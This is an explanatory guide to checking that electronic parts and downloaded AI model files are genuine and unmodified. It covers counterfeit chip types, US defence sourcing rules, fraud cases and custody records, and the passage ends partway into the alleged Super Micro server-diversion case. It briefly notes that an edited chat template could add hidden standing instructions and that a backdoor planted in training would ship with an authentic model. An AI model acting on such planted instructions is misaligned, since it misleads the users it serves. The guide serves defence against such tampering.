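# Verifying that hardware and AI model files are genuine and unmodified

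## What it means for a part or a file to be genuine

Provenance verification means establishing where an item came from and what has happened to it since. Buyers of electronic parts have long needed it. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2013) dates counterfeit chips back to at least the 1970s. A chip may pass through several brokers between the factory and a circuit board, and any of them can swap it, relabel it or misdescribe it. People who download AI models now have a similar problem. A developer publishes a trained model as a set of files, other people copy, convert and re-upload them, and whoever runs a copy has to decide whether it is what its name suggests.

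Buyers who ask whether an item is genuine tend to combine three separate questions, about its authenticity, integrity and function. An item is authentic if the party named as its source made or published it. It has integrity if nobody has changed it since a stated moment, such as manufacture or release. The question about function is whether it does what it should.

### One property without the others

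An item can be authentic and still have lost its integrity. DSIAC's *Combating Counterfeit Components in the DoD Supply Chain*, an article from a US defence information centre, describes chips in C-130J Hercules transport aircraft. Samsung had made them in the 1990s, but a company in China had recycled and remarked them. A buyer who checked only whether Samsung made the chips would have correctly confirmed that it did. Samsung said that "it is not possible to project the reliability" of used parts.

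A part or file can also be unmodified without being genuine. A cloned chip may reach the buyer exactly as it left the factory, so it has integrity in the strict sense, but the company whose logo it carries did not make it. This is even easier to do with files. An impostor can upload a model under a well-known developer's name and publish its checksum, and every download will match it.

Function is the easiest property for buyers to test, but it is poor evidence for the other two. In the *2025 Annual Report* of ERAI, a private organisation that collects reports of bad parts from the industry, Akhoundov reports that 24% of that year's suspect counterfeits had passed electrical testing and only 12% had failed it. Akhoundov thinks the true share of passes is higher, because companies often leave passed tests out of their reports. Somebody already had reason to doubt these parts, so the figure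 is not the pass rate for counterfeits in general, but it does show that a working part is not necessarily genuine.

A part can be authentic and unchanged and still fail. Every manufacturer ships some chips with defects that its production tests miss and that only show up in use (Guin, Huang and colleagues, 2014, *Counterfeit Integrated Circuits*). ERAI therefore classes a part that has only failed an electrical test as "nonconforming", and 31% of its 2025 reports fell into that class alone. Similarly, a model can give bad answers on the task at hand even when its files are bit-for-bit identical to the developer's release.

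### What the law calls a counterfeit part

The electronics trade uses the word "counterfeit" more broadly than everyday speech, where it means a knock-off. At its hearing on the defence supply chain, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2011) noted that the definition used by the US Department of Defense and its contractors covers used parts presented as new, as well as fakes.

The current contract clause, *Contractor Counterfeit Electronic Part Detection and Avoidance System* (2023), defines a counterfeit electronic part as an "unlawful or unauthorized reproduction, substitution, or alteration" that someone has knowingly misrepresented as an authentic, unmodified part from the original manufacturer or from a source with written authority. The definition includes used parts sold as new and parts with a false grade, serial number, lot number, date code or performance figure. The Department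 of Defense's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 46* replaced the surrounding rules from 1 February 2026 but keeps this wording.

The word "knowingly" matters in practice because neither a buyer nor a laboratory can see what the seller knew. The clause therefore has a second category, the suspect counterfeit, for which credible evidence such as an inspection or a test need only give reasonable doubt that the part is authentic. Nearly everything that buyers and test houses find falls into this category. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, sent chips to an independent laboratory for *DOD Supply Chain* (2012), "suspect counterfeit" was the strongest verdict the laboratory would give.

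The defence definition covers authenticity and integrity, but it covers function only where someone has lied about it. Under this definition, a manufacturer that ships a bad chip in good faith has not sold a counterfeit. The Semiconductor Industry Association quotes a broader definition, published by the US Department of Commerce in 2010, which includes any part that fails to meet the original maker's performance standards and does not mention what anyone knew. The association called that definition excellent but conceded that no definition was universally accepted. An auditor who compares counterfeit rates from two sources should check which definition each used, because the same lot can count as counterfeit under one and not the other.

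### The seven kinds of counterfeit

Guin and colleagues sort counterfeit chips into seven kinds, and most later work follows something close to their list.

Recycled parts are parts that someone removes from old circuit boards, cleans, repackages, prints with new markings and sells as new. Counterfeiters can also remark unused parts, replacing the original marking with that of a higher grade so that a commercial chip passes as an industrial or military one. A chip's grade tells buyers the conditions, above all the temperatures, in which the maker promises it will work. Sometimes the remarked chip is a different product. GAO bought a chip sold as a multiplexer, which lets a system read several signals at one place, and when the laboratory applied a solvent, it found remnants of a different manufacturer's name and part number under the marking.

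Overproduction is a fraud by insiders. Many chip designers own no factory and pay a contractor, called a foundry, to make their chips. A dishonest foundry can make more than the contract allows and sell the surplus. According to *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), those chips have the same specification as the legitimate ones, but the foundry has no duty to validate them. A clone is a copy that someone makes without the design owner's consent, after taking a real chip apart or stealing the design files. Occasionally the quantity for sale reveals this sort of fraud. Omnetics, a maker of connectors, told ERAI that distributors in China were offering more of its product than it had ever manufactured.

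Out-of-specification parts failed the maker's tests and should have been scrapped, but a foundry or test house shipped them as good, or a thief stole and sold them. *Digital Twin for Secure Semiconductor Lifecycle Management* (2022) describes a scenario in which the foundry or test house ships them without the design company's knowledge. Forged papers are a separate category because a seller can attach a false certificate or revision history to any chip. Tampered parts have a deliberate change to the silicon, package or built-in software that may make the device misbehave under certain conditions or leak secrets.

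The kinds differ in which of the three properties they lack:

| Kind | Did the named company make it? | Is it unchanged since manufacture? | Does it work as ordered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recycled, sold as new | Usually | No | Often at first, with a shorter life |
| Remarked to a higher grade | Usually | No, the marking is false | Perhaps not at the limits of that grade |
| Overproduced | Its contractor did, without authority | Yes | Uncertain, as nobody need have tested it |
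| Cloned | No | Yes | Depends on the quality of the copy |
| Out of specification | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sold with forged papers | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tampered with | Often | No, unless the change came during manufacture | Usually, until the hidden change takes effect |

No column has a "no" in every row, so a buyer who checks only one property will let some kinds through. Overproduced parts are the most difficult. *A Non-invasive Technique to Detect Authentic/Counterfeit SRAM Chips* (2021) proposes an electrical test for memory chips that should catch recycled, remarked and cloned ones. It acknowledges that the test may miss overproduced chips and those with forged documents, since these usually come from the same designer and factory as genuine chips. Guin and colleagues cite a figure that recycled and remarked parts account for more than 80% of counterfeit incidents. That figure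 covers only counterfeits that somebody noticed, so the kinds that are hardest to notice probably make up a larger share of all counterfeits than of reported ones.

### What a model's files contain

A checkpoint is the saved form of a trained model. It is a folder of files, and four things in it matter here.

The weights take up by far the most space. Also called parameters, they are the numbers adjusted during training, and they hold what the model has learned. A single weight might be 0.0173. At the usual 16 bits (two bytes) each, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model fill 140 gigabytes, which developers normally split over a few dozen files.

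The tokenizer converts text into integers for the model. It splits a word such as "unlocked" into pieces, perhaps "un" and "locked", and looks up each piece's integer in a table. If someone swaps two entries in that table, the model receives the wrong integers for those pieces even though its weights are intact.

The configuration is a short text file containing the values that software needs to assemble the model, such as the number of layers, their width, and the number of entries in the tokenizer's table. A wrong value may stop the model from loading, or let it load but run badly.

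The chat template is a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. It puts markers around each message so that the model can tell the user's words from its own earlier replies, and it can add standing instructions. Someone who edits the template could add a line such as "recommend this company's products where possible" and affect every conversation without changing the weights. The tokenizer, configuration and template together take up only megabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for the weights. A check that covers only the weights therefore covers nearly all of the data but misses several of the files that are easiest for an attacker to tamper with.

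### Hashes, signatures and certificates

Files have a large advantage over chips, because a copy can be perfect and a computer can confirm that it is. The computer does this with a hash function, which takes a file of any size and produces a short value of fixed length, called a digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces a digest of 64 characters. The words "hello" and "Hello" differ by a single bit in a computer's memory, but the digest of the first begins 2cf24dba and the digest of the second begins 185f8db3. Changing one bit of a 140-gigabyte model, out of about 1.1 trillion, also produces a different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 digest as a given one.

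A buyer computes the digest of the received file and compares it with a reference value from a trusted source. A match establishes integrity, meaning that the file has not changed since someone computed the reference value, but it does not establish authenticity. If the reference value came from the same web page as the file, anyone who replaced the file could have replaced the value too.

A digital signature closes part of that gap. The signer has two linked keys, a private one kept secret and a public one that anyone may have. Suppose a developer writes a text file containing "release 1.0" followed by the digest of the weights, and signs it with the private key. If someone else changes 1.0 to 1.1, or alters one character of the digest, anyone who checks the signature with the public key will see the check fail, and a new valid signature can't be made without the private key. Several signing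 formats exist for models, all based on this idea.

Checking a signature does not establish who owns the key. An impostor can generate a pair of keys in a second and put a famous name on them. A certificate addresses this problem by providing a statement, signed by a third party, that a particular public key belongs to a particular name. When someone opens a bank's website, for example, the browser checks that a certificate authority, an organisation that browser makers have chosen to trust, has vouched for the site's key. The buyer then relies on the authority, and if the authority was careless, or a thief has taken the private key, the signature check will still pass.

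Parts dealers use "certificate" for something much weaker. A certificate of conformance is a seller's or manufacturer's signed statement that a lot matches the order. It is usually a sheet of paper or a PDF, and no calculation can check it against the chips in the box.

### A thousand chips and a 70-billion-parameter model

Suppose a company maintains equipment built around a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a logic chip that the customer configures after buying it. The manufacturer has stopped making that chip. The company needs 1,000 of them, new and of the original grade, because a different chip would mean redesigning the board and requalifying the whole system.

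Counterfeiters often target this kind of buyer. Programmable logic was the part type most often reported to ERAI in 2025, making up over 15% of the 748 parts on its list, and Akhoundov puts the share of obsolete parts at 60%. One close precedent dates from December 2009, when an ice-detection module failed on a P-8A Poseidon, a US Navy patrol aircraft that Boeing builds. AIN's *Senate Inquiry Finds Widespread Counterfeit Components* (2012) reports that the suspect part was an FPGA that Xilinx had originally made but no longer produced. Brookings' *The Hidden Dangers of Chop Shop Electronics* traces the part through companies in California, Florida and Japan to a Chinese firm that had apparently sold used Xilinx chips as new. BAE Systems, a reputable supplier that had sold Boeing the module, ended up with about 300 suspect FPGAs, many of them untested.

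For the buyer of 1,000 chips, authenticity means that the original manufacturer made them, integrity means that nobody has used or remarked them, and function means that they meet the data sheet at the grade ordered. Chips in the same delivery may differ on these points. In one of its purchases, GAO found silicon of different sizes inside packages that the seller had supplied under a single part number.

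In the other case, a team wants to run an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on its own servers. The model's developer lets anyone download the weights. The team wants to know whether the named developer published the files, whether all of them are as released, and whether the model behaves acceptably. Even a perfect copy could behave unacceptably, because a backdoor planted in training would be part of the authentic release. The team does not have to worry about variation between units, because it can check every copy of a file against the same digest.

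A team whose accelerator card has 80 gigabytes of memory cannot fit 140 gigabytes of weights on it, so it may be tempted to use a quantised copy, which stores each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 and takes up roughly 35 gigabytes. Volunteers with no connection to the developer often make these copies. The team cannot check such a copy directly against the developer's digests, because the conversion rewrites the weight files entirely.

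## Choosing a supplier for physical parts

The choice of seller largely determines how much checking the parts will need later. Authorised distributors have a contract or written authority from the original manufacturer to stock and sell its parts. Brokers and independent distributors, who make up the open market, sell without that authority. Some of what they sell is genuine, such as a factory's surplus stock, but the buyer has to find out where it has been.

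### What a manufacturer's authorisation secures

The standard AS6496 sets the rules for authorised distributors. SAE International, a standards body for aerospace and vehicle engineering, adopted it in August 2014. ECIA, a trade association whose members include authorised distributors, summarises the requirements in *SAE AS6496 Anti-Counterfeiting Standard*.

The most important rule is that a distributor may buy a manufacturer's parts only from that manufacturer or from another of its authorised distributors. If it buys them anywhere else, the resale doesn't count as authorised distribution. It must also keep authorised stock separate from all other stock in the warehouse.

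Returns are the obvious way for bad parts to get into good stock, so the rules for them are strict. The distributor has to match returned parts against its own sales records, including the date code (when the part was made) and lot code (which batch it came from) where it has them. If the codes are missing or do not match, it should treat the parts as suspected counterfeits. It must also check for signs of alteration or repackaging. A distributor that skips these checks may not resell the parts. Any part returned by a broker is considered suspect even before it is checked.

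The buyer also gets the manufacturer's full warranty. Besides its financial value, the warranty gives the buyer a way to contact the manufacturer, which can best judge whether a part is genuine.

All this is good evidence, though not proof, that a part is genuine, because it closes the usual routes by which recycled and remarked chips reach buyers. Authorisation covers particular sales, and a company authorised for one manufacturer's parts may sell another's without authority. AS6496 requires the distributor to disclose this in writing when it quotes, so the buyer should check the quotation for the exact part as well as the company's name. A distributor may also follow the returns rules badly. If a factory ships out-of-specification chips as good ones, an authorised distributor will pass them on unknowingly. ECIA describes what distributors must do, not how often they do it.

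Two other SAE standards cover the rest of the trade. AS6081 applies to independent distributors and brokers, and to authorised distributors when they sell outside their agreement with the manufacturer. AS5553 applies to companies that buy parts and build them into equipment. AS6081 certification is a reason to prefer one broker over another that lacks it, but it does not mean that the manufacturer has authorised the broker.

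### The order of sources in US defence contracts

The Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Department of Defense's purchasing rules, requires US defence contractors to choose sources of electronic parts from three ranked tiers (clause 252.246-7008(b), *Sources of Electronic Parts*, 2023). A contractor may move down a tier when the one above cannot supply the part, but not to get a lower price.

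The first tier covers parts that are still in production or in stock at a first-tier source. The contractor must buy them from the original manufacturer, one of its authorised suppliers, or a supplier that gets such parts only from those two. The manufacturer has not authorised this last kind of supplier, so the contractor depends on the supplier's records to show that it never buys elsewhere. The clause also counts a contract manufacturer as an original manufacturer, which is a little awkward because the contract factory is best placed to overproduce.

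The second tier covers parts that are out of production and not in stock at any first-tier source. The contractor may choose and approve its own suppliers for these parts, but it must use established industry standards to do so, and it assumes responsibility for the authenticity of what they deliver. The clause does not name a particular standard. The government may review the choice, but the contractor can go ahead unless the government tells it not to.

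Government review of a supplier gives contractors very little protection. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement* (2018), a notice that amended the clause, explained in response to contractors' questions that review is not mandatory and that the contractor remains responsible for authenticity whether or not the government approves the supplier. If the government rejects a supplier halfway through a contract, the contractor cannot claim a higher price or a later delivery date on that ground. The notice estimated that at most 148 contractors a year would be using such suppliers when officials reviewed their purchasing, and that at most 15 of those reviews would find a problem.

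Every other source falls into the third tier. The contractor must promptly notify the contracting officer in writing, take responsibility for inspecting, testing and authenticating the parts, and show the government the results on request. The same duties apply if a subcontractor other than the original manufacturer refuses to accept the clause. They also apply to parts from any source if the contractor cannot confirm that they are new and have not been mixed with used or returned stock.

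Shortages are easy to misclassify under this scheme. Suppose a chip is still in production, but every authorised distributor has sold out and the factory quotes a year's wait. The second tier does not apply, because it covers only parts that are out of production. If a contractor cannot wait and buys from a broker, the purchase falls in the third tier, even if the contractor has used and approved that broker for years.

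| Source | When the contractor may use it | Who answers for authenticity |
|---|---|---|
| Original manufacturer, its authorised suppliers, or sellers that buy only from them | Always, and first | The contractor must be able to trace the parts to the manufacturer, or else test them |
| Supplier that the contractor has approved | The part is out of production and no first-tier source has stock | The contractor, even if the government has approved the supplier |
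| Any other source | Neither of the above can supply the part | The contractor, which must notify the government and test |
| Government stock | The contract allows it | The government, which must replace counterfeits free of charge |

Class deviation 2026-O0035, which replaced DFARS part 246 in February 2026, also reprints the sourcing clause. The clause keeps its January 2023 date, and paragraph (b) is identical except for one accidentally repeated word. The January 2023 wording is therefore still in force, and the deviation will stay in effect until the Department of Defense rescinds it or writes it into the permanent rules.

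Someone drafting a contract should still look for a later version. The department, now called the Department of War, revised its deviation for part 206 only five weeks after issuing it, according to its list, *DFARS Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Class Deviations*.

### GAO's undercover purchases

The best-known test of the open market ran from August 2011 to February 2012. GAO set up a fictitious company, with an invented owner, employees and website, and applied to join three online platforms that sell hard-to-find military-grade parts. Two accepted the company and one rejected it. None contacted its references.

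GAO then asked for quotations and received replies from 396 vendors, 334 of them in China. It bought 16 parts, choosing for each the first vendor among the cheapest that supplied enough information to complete the purchase. The parts came from 13 vendors, all in China, and none of the parts was legitimate.

The sixteen-out-of-sixteen result is less damning than it sounds, because no genuine part could have filled nine of the orders. In five, GAO asked for a real part with a date code later than the last date of manufacture. In another four, it used part numbers that do not exist. These nine purchases do show that some vendors will supply whatever a customer requests.

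The other seven orders were for real part numbers that were obsolete or rare, and an honest seller with the right stock could have filled them. The laboratory judged all seven parts to be suspect counterfeits. They came from only five vendors, which GAO had picked on price, and GAO warned against using the results to infer how common counterfeits are. But the results do show what can happen to a buyer who looks for a rare part on an open platform and takes the cheapest offer.

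### Fake memory and swapped returns

The more recent failures have come from a memory shortage, which has made ordinary consumer parts worth faking. The average price of a 32-gigabyte kit of DDR5, the current generation of computer memory, rose from $72 to $392 in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *DDR5 scalper bots now outnumber shoppers 10 to 1* (2026).

Some fakes are crude. *Fake DDR5 sticks with dummy plastic chips are the latest RAM scam* (Thubron, 2026) describes a laptop module with a Samsung label and chips marked as SK Hynix. The buyer cut open one of the chips and found only plastic or fibreglass, with no silicon. Similar modules had reportedly turned up on Japanese second-hand sites, at least one sold as untested "junk" with no returns.

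Other counterfeits are much more convincing. In *Мошенники научились маскировать DDR4 под DDR5* (2026), the Russian technology site iXBT reports one buyer's account of an apparently unopened Kingston DDR5 module that would not run. The metal heat spreader hid older DDR4 chips with a marking that Micron uses for DDR5. Some Micron chips of both generations come in the same 9 by 11 millimetre package, but DDR4 has 78 contacts and DDR5 has 82, so the chips left some pads on the board empty. The buyer could see this only after taking the module apart.

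Manufacturers can also struggle to identify counterfeits. In Tom's Hardware's *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces, impacting company sales* (2026), a spokesperson for the memory brand V-Color said that, as far as the company could tell, the copies had the same circuit board and heat spreader as its genuine modules. The company was relying on customers' reports and had not handled a copy itself. Another brand, G.Skill, advised people to buy from official partners. The advice is sound, although both companies profit when people follow it.

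A careful buyer might have avoided the sellers or marketplaces in all of these cases, but two cases from December 2025 are more worrying because the seller was Amazon itself. In one, a customer opened a Corsair DDR5 kit and found DDR4 modules under the DDR5 heat spreaders. Accounts differ on whether the kit was sold as new. Ferreira's *Unlucky Amazon shopper orders DDR5 memory but gets DDR4* reports that the listing carried no second-hand label and read "Sold and Dispatched by Amazon". Club386's *DDR5 RAM scammers con unfortunate gamer with dressed up DDR4* reports that the kit came from Amazon Warehouse, so it was not brand new, and that an earlier customer had swapped the modules before returning it.

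The other case involves stock sold as new. PC Gamer's *The rampocalypse has developed a whole new style of scam* describes a plastic-wrapped kit from Amazon Spain that contained two very old DDR2 modules with DDR5 stickers, plus a metal plate probably added to make up the weight. Most likely someone had bought a genuine kit, replaced the contents, resealed the box and returned it for a refund. This is an inference from what was in the box, because nobody has published the kit's history.

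A distributor following AS6496 would have had to verify such a return before restocking it. Matching codes alone might not have been enough, because the heat spreaders in the Corsair case seem to have been the originals. Any codes printed on them would have matched the sales record, and only inspecting the modules underneath would have revealed the swap. Corsair has since moved some kits into sealed clear plastic, with a label that tears when someone opens the pack.

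A buyer who chooses a good distributor can still end up dealing with an impostor. Someone can easily register a web address one letter away from a well-known distributor's, copy its logo and send quotations in its name. Buyers can guard against this by finding the distributor through the list on the manufacturer's own website and using the contact details there, rather than those in an email. Payment details are also worth checking. Two of GAO's vendors traded under different names but gave identical payment information, although GAO noted that there could be an innocent explanation.

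### Counterfeit Cisco equipment

Onur Aksoy's case shows how long a seller of counterfeits can stay in business. He ran at least 19 companies, about 15 Amazon storefronts and at least 10 eBay storefronts, according to the Department of Justice's *CEO of Dozens of Companies Sentenced to 78 Months in Prison* (2024). They imported tens of thousands of network devices from China and Hong Kong with counterfeit Cisco labels, boxes and documentation.

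Most of the devices were older, cheaper models, some of them discarded, that counterfeiters in China had modified to pass as newer, more expensive ones. The counterfeiters often added pirated Cisco software, as well as components that bypassed Cisco's hardware authenticity checks. Many of the devices failed or malfunctioned. Investigators found some in hospitals, schools and military systems, including platforms that supported F-15 and F-22 fighters.

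Customs officers seized about 180 shipments between 2014 and 2022, but Aksoy often kept ordering from the same supplier afterwards. Cisco sent him seven letters demanding that he stop, and he had his lawyer answer at least two of them with forged documents. His businesses took in over $100 million. He pleaded guilty in 2023 and agreed to pay Cisco $100 million in restitution. The Department of Justice (2022) put the goods' retail value at over $1 billion when it announced the indictment, but the sentencing announcement mentions only "hundreds of millions of dollars".

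A customer looking at one of these storefronts saw none of this. Aksoy owned about 25 of them, so even someone who compared several offers might have been looking only at his. Asking Cisco whether the seller was authorised would probably have helped more than any amount of studying the listing.

### Parts that are out of production

Authorised sources cannot supply every discontinued part, which is the usual objection to buying only from them. Equipment in aircraft, power stations and hospitals often outlives the chips inside it, and the second tier of the DFARS clause exists for this reason. But fewer parts are unavailable from authorised sources than the objection suggests. The Department of Defense considers a part obsolete only once neither the original manufacturer nor an authorised aftermarket manufacturer can supply it, and authorised distributors may have stock left for years after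 production ends. Obsolescence also cannot be the only reason people buy on the open market, since roughly 40% of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 were not obsolete.

An authorised aftermarket manufacturer makes a part from the original company's designs or specifications, under contract with that company or with its written permission. DFARS puts these manufacturers in the first tier of suppliers. The buyer usually pays more per chip than the original price and may have to accept a minimum order and a long wait. A cautious customer may also want to requalify the part, since it comes from a new production run.

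A lifetime buy is an order, placed before the manufacturer's closing date, for all the parts the equipment will ever need. If a company uses 100 chips a year at $200 each and expects to need them for ten years, it spends $200,000 upfront. On average, half of that stock is on the shelf, so at a financing cost of 8% a year, holding it costs about $80,000 over the decade, before storage. The greater risk is a bad forecast. If the company turns out to need 130 chips a year, it runs out before the end of the eighth year and has to buy on the open market after all.

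Redesigning the board around a current chip removes the problem for a while. The cost is mostly fixed, because engineers must change the circuit, adapt the software and requalify the system regardless of how many units the company builds. At an assumed $900,000, a redesign adds $900 to each of 1,000 units but only $90 to each of 10,000. A redesign therefore suits products with many years of production left and is hard to justify for a small fleet that will soon be retired.

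### Buying the 1,000 FPGAs

The company that needs 1,000 discontinued FPGAs has presumably missed the deadline for a lifetime buy. It should first ask the manufacturer which distributors still hold that exact part number, including the grade, and whether it has licensed an aftermarket manufacturer. If authorised distributors have only 400, the company should buy those and look elsewhere for the other 600. It should store the two groups separately, because once they are mixed, it can't trust any part more than those from the worst source.

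Suppose an aftermarket manufacturer would make all 1,000 parts for $400 each, while a broker offers them at $150 each. The first option costs $400,000. The second costs $150,000 plus, say, $30,000 for laboratory tests, so it saves $220,000. The company has to weigh that saving against the chance that counterfeits get past the tests and into its equipment. If finding and replacing them would cost $2 million, the expected loss cancels the saving once that chance reaches 11% (220,000 divided by 2,000,000). If the equipment is critical and the loss would be $10 million, the threshold is 2.2%.

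These prices are invented, but the calculation works with real ones. The probability is harder to get, since neither GAO's sample nor a list of counterfeits that somebody happened to notice can provide it. A manager who wants to use the broker should at least have to write down an estimate of it and defend it.

If no authorised source has the chips and a redesign costs too much, the company will have to use the open market. It should favour a broker that works to AS6081 and ask for photographs of the markings, including the date and lot codes, before it pays. The manufacturer may be able to tell whether it made that part with those codes. In GAO's investigation, one manufacturer confirmed that the date code on a batch was impossible.

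The company could also do as GAO did and ask each broker to quote for chips with a date code later than the end of production. A broker that offers to supply them either has not checked its stock or is willing to mark chips to order. If the FPGAs are for a defence contract, the company will be answerable for their authenticity, whatever the broker has promised.

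## Keeping and checking chain-of-custody records

A chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held an item, and when, from its origin to the present holder. Suppose the company that needs 1,000 FPGAs has bought 400 from an authorised distributor and 600 from a broker. The first 400 have a short chain because they went from the manufacturer to the distributor to the company. The other 600 may have passed through four or five businesses, and the broker may be able to name only the one that sold them to it.

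With a complete record, the company can ask each earlier holder to confirm what it bought and sold. The record also limits the damage if a counterfeit turns up later, because the company can work out which equipment contains chips from the same lot.

### From the factory to the circuit board

The record starts with the codes that the manufacturer prints on the chips. A date code often has four digits for the year and week, so 1423 would mean the 23rd week of 2014. Thousands of chips can share the same date and lot codes, so these codes identify a batch but not an individual chip. Larger items such as servers usually also have individual serial numbers.

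The manufacturer packs the chips in trays or reels, seals them in a bag and labels it with the part number, quantity and codes. An intact seal suggests that nobody has opened the bag since it was sealed, but it does not show who sealed it, because anyone can buy blank bags, a label printer and a heat sealer. Numbered seals are harder to fake if the sender gives the buyer the numbers separately from the shipment. Distributors sometimes open a bag for honest reasons, such as when a customer orders half a reel. They should then record the split and copy the original codes onto the new label.

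Every business that resells the chips should supply a certificate of conformance and pass along the certificates it received. A useful certificate names the seller and buyer and gives the order number, part number, quantity, and date and lot codes. The buyer on each certificate should be the seller on the next, and the quantity should never increase. A dishonest seller can evade these checks by copying a genuine certificate. For example, a broker that once bought 600 real chips can attach the same certificate to any number of later deliveries, and each will look properly documented.

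When the chips arrive, the receiving inspector photographs the packaging before opening it, counts the chips, and compares their markings with the bag label, the certificate and the order. If anything does not match, the lot should stay in a locked quarantine area until someone explains the difference. The person who negotiated the purchase should not do this inspection alone, because they have a reason to want the delivery to pass.

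Accepted chips go into locked, dry storage, with each lot in its own container. From then on, the company records every movement, including the codes, the number of chips, and the names of the people who handed them over and received them. With invented figures, a shortened log for the 600 broker chips might look like this:

| Event | Change | Balance |
|---|---|---|
| Received from the broker, seals intact | +600 | 600 |
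| Sent to a laboratory for destructive tests | −5 | 595 |
| Issued to the assembly line | −200 | 395 |
| Returned unused from the assembly line | +12 | 407 |
| Stock count | 409 found | 2 too many |

A surplus like this is more worrying than a shortage. If two chips were missing, someone might have dropped them. Unless someone miscounted, two extra chips must have come from somewhere else, so the company can no longer be sure that the other 407 are the ones it received.

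At installation, the assembler records each board's serial number and the lot its chip came from. If each board takes one chip and a test later finds a counterfeit among the broker's chips, the company has to recall 188 boards. Without this record, it would have to suspect every board it had built.

### Traceability in US defence contracts

Paragraph (c) of the DFARS clause on sources of electronic parts makes some of this a contractual duty for any contractor that is neither a part's original manufacturer nor an authorised supplier of it. The contractor must have processes for tracking parts from the original manufacturer until the government accepts the finished product. This includes parts inside an assembly, so a contractor that buys a complete circuit board must be able to trace the chips on it.

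The processes must be "risk-based", taking into account what would happen if the part failed. A contractor can therefore put more effort into a flight-control chip than into one that controls an indicator light. The paragraph lets the contractor decide which records are sufficient and does not prescribe certificates, seals or serial numbers. An auditor can test the records by picking one chip on a delivered board and asking the contractor to trace it back to the factory.

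If the contractor cannot trace a part to its original manufacturer, it must inspect, test and authenticate the part to existing industry standards. It must keep either the traceability or the test records and show them to the government on request. Paragraph (c) does not itself require the contractor to report a break in the traceability record, but the purchasing rules described earlier require a report if the contractor cannot confirm that the part is new.

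Contractors must also include the substance of the clause in subcontracts for electronic parts or assemblies, including commercial products, unless the subcontractor is the original manufacturer. A contractor that takes parts from the government's stock must still comply with paragraph (c), but it may charge the cost of any required testing of those parts to the contract.

### Confirming the papers with their issuers

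A file of certificates can be complete and consistent but still false. *When Documentation Becomes THE Risk* (Heinichen, ERAI, April 2026) describes a contract manufacturer that gave its customers test reports from an independent laboratory. The parts had reportedly come from a distributor in China, which claimed to have sent them to the laboratory on the manufacturer's behalf. The laboratory told ERAI that the reports were counterfeit and that it had never tested the parts.

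ERAI then issued an industry alert against the contract manufacturer, which replied that it had relied entirely on its distributor's documents and had not known they were false. Heinichen compares passing on an unchecked report to passing on uninspected parts. The comparison seems fair, since a phone call to the laboratory would have been enough to expose the fraud. But the account names none of the companies, so outsiders cannot check it.

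A buyer who receives a test report should contact the laboratory using details from another source, because a forged report may give a false phone number. The laboratory can confirm that it did the tests, that the part numbers, lot codes and results match its records, and that the seller has not removed a page that showed a failure. The US Commerce Department's 2010 definition, which the Semiconductor Industry Association quotes, counts a real chip with false documentation as counterfeit.

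The manufacturer can check a chip's date and lot codes, and may also be able to tell the buyer how many chips it made with those codes and which distributor received them. Codes the manufacturer never used are strong evidence of fraud, but a match is much weaker evidence that the chip is genuine, because counterfeiters can copy the codes from a genuine chip.

Some manufacturers will not help buyers who used unauthorised sellers. Apex Microtechnology's *Counterfeit Product Policy* limits support to parts bought through its current or former authorised distributors. This gives customers a reason to use those distributors, but it denies help to the buyers who most need it. Someone planning to buy on the open market should check the manufacturer's policy before paying.

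Buyers can check some dates themselves, because manufacturers often announce when they will take the last orders for a part and ship the last units. If a chip's date code is later than the end of production, or earlier than the product's launch, the marking is false. A certificate dated before the chips it lists could have been made is also false. These checks catch only careless counterfeiters, but some vendors have sold chips with impossible date codes to GAO.

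Quantities are harder for a counterfeiter to get right, because several sellers may be using the same codes without knowing about each other. Omnetics, the connector maker, could tell that something was wrong because it found more of its product on offer than it had made. A buyer who tries the same comparison should allow for double counting, because brokers sometimes advertise stock they do not hold, and the same 500 genuine chips may appear in several listings.

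Another common check is to search databases of known counterfeits for the part number. This is worth doing, but a clean result is only weak evidence that the part is genuine, because 81.1% of the parts reported to ERAI in 2025 had never been reported before, according to Akhoundov.

### The risk at each transfer

Each time a lot changes hands, someone could swap it. Suppose a lot goes through five transfers, each with a 1% chance of an undetected swap. The probability that it gets through all five without one is 0.99⁵, or about 0.951, so the chance of at least one undetected swap is about 4.9%.

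The 1% is only an illustration, since undetected swaps cannot be counted directly. The calculation also assumes that the transfers are independent, which would be wrong if, for example, the same dishonest courier handled three of them. This assumption has a limited effect, because with a 1% chance at each transfer, the overall chance of an undetected swap must be between 1% and 5%, however the transfers are connected.

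The assumed 1% risk per transfer makes far more difference. If one of the five transfers goes through a careless broker with a 10% chance of an undetected swap, the total risk rises to 13.5%. Shortening the chain also helps. If the factory sells to a distributor who sells to the user, there are only two transfers, and at 1% each the total is about 2%. Halving the risk at each of the five transfers instead would give a total of 2.5%.

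### The Super Micro dummy servers

A US criminal case shows what can go wrong when inspectors identify equipment by its labels. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to Super Micro Computer, an American server manufacturer, with conspiring to send servers containing advanced Nvidia AI chips to China without the required US export licences. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder who was then on the board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor.

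The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers between 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors allege that the servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to the company, which had them repackaged in unmarked boxes and shipped to China. At least $510 million of equipment allegedly took this route in a few weeks in April and May 2025.

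Super Micro had a compliance team whose job was to prevent diversion. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, describes how the team put shipments on hold and started audits as the orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as though the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

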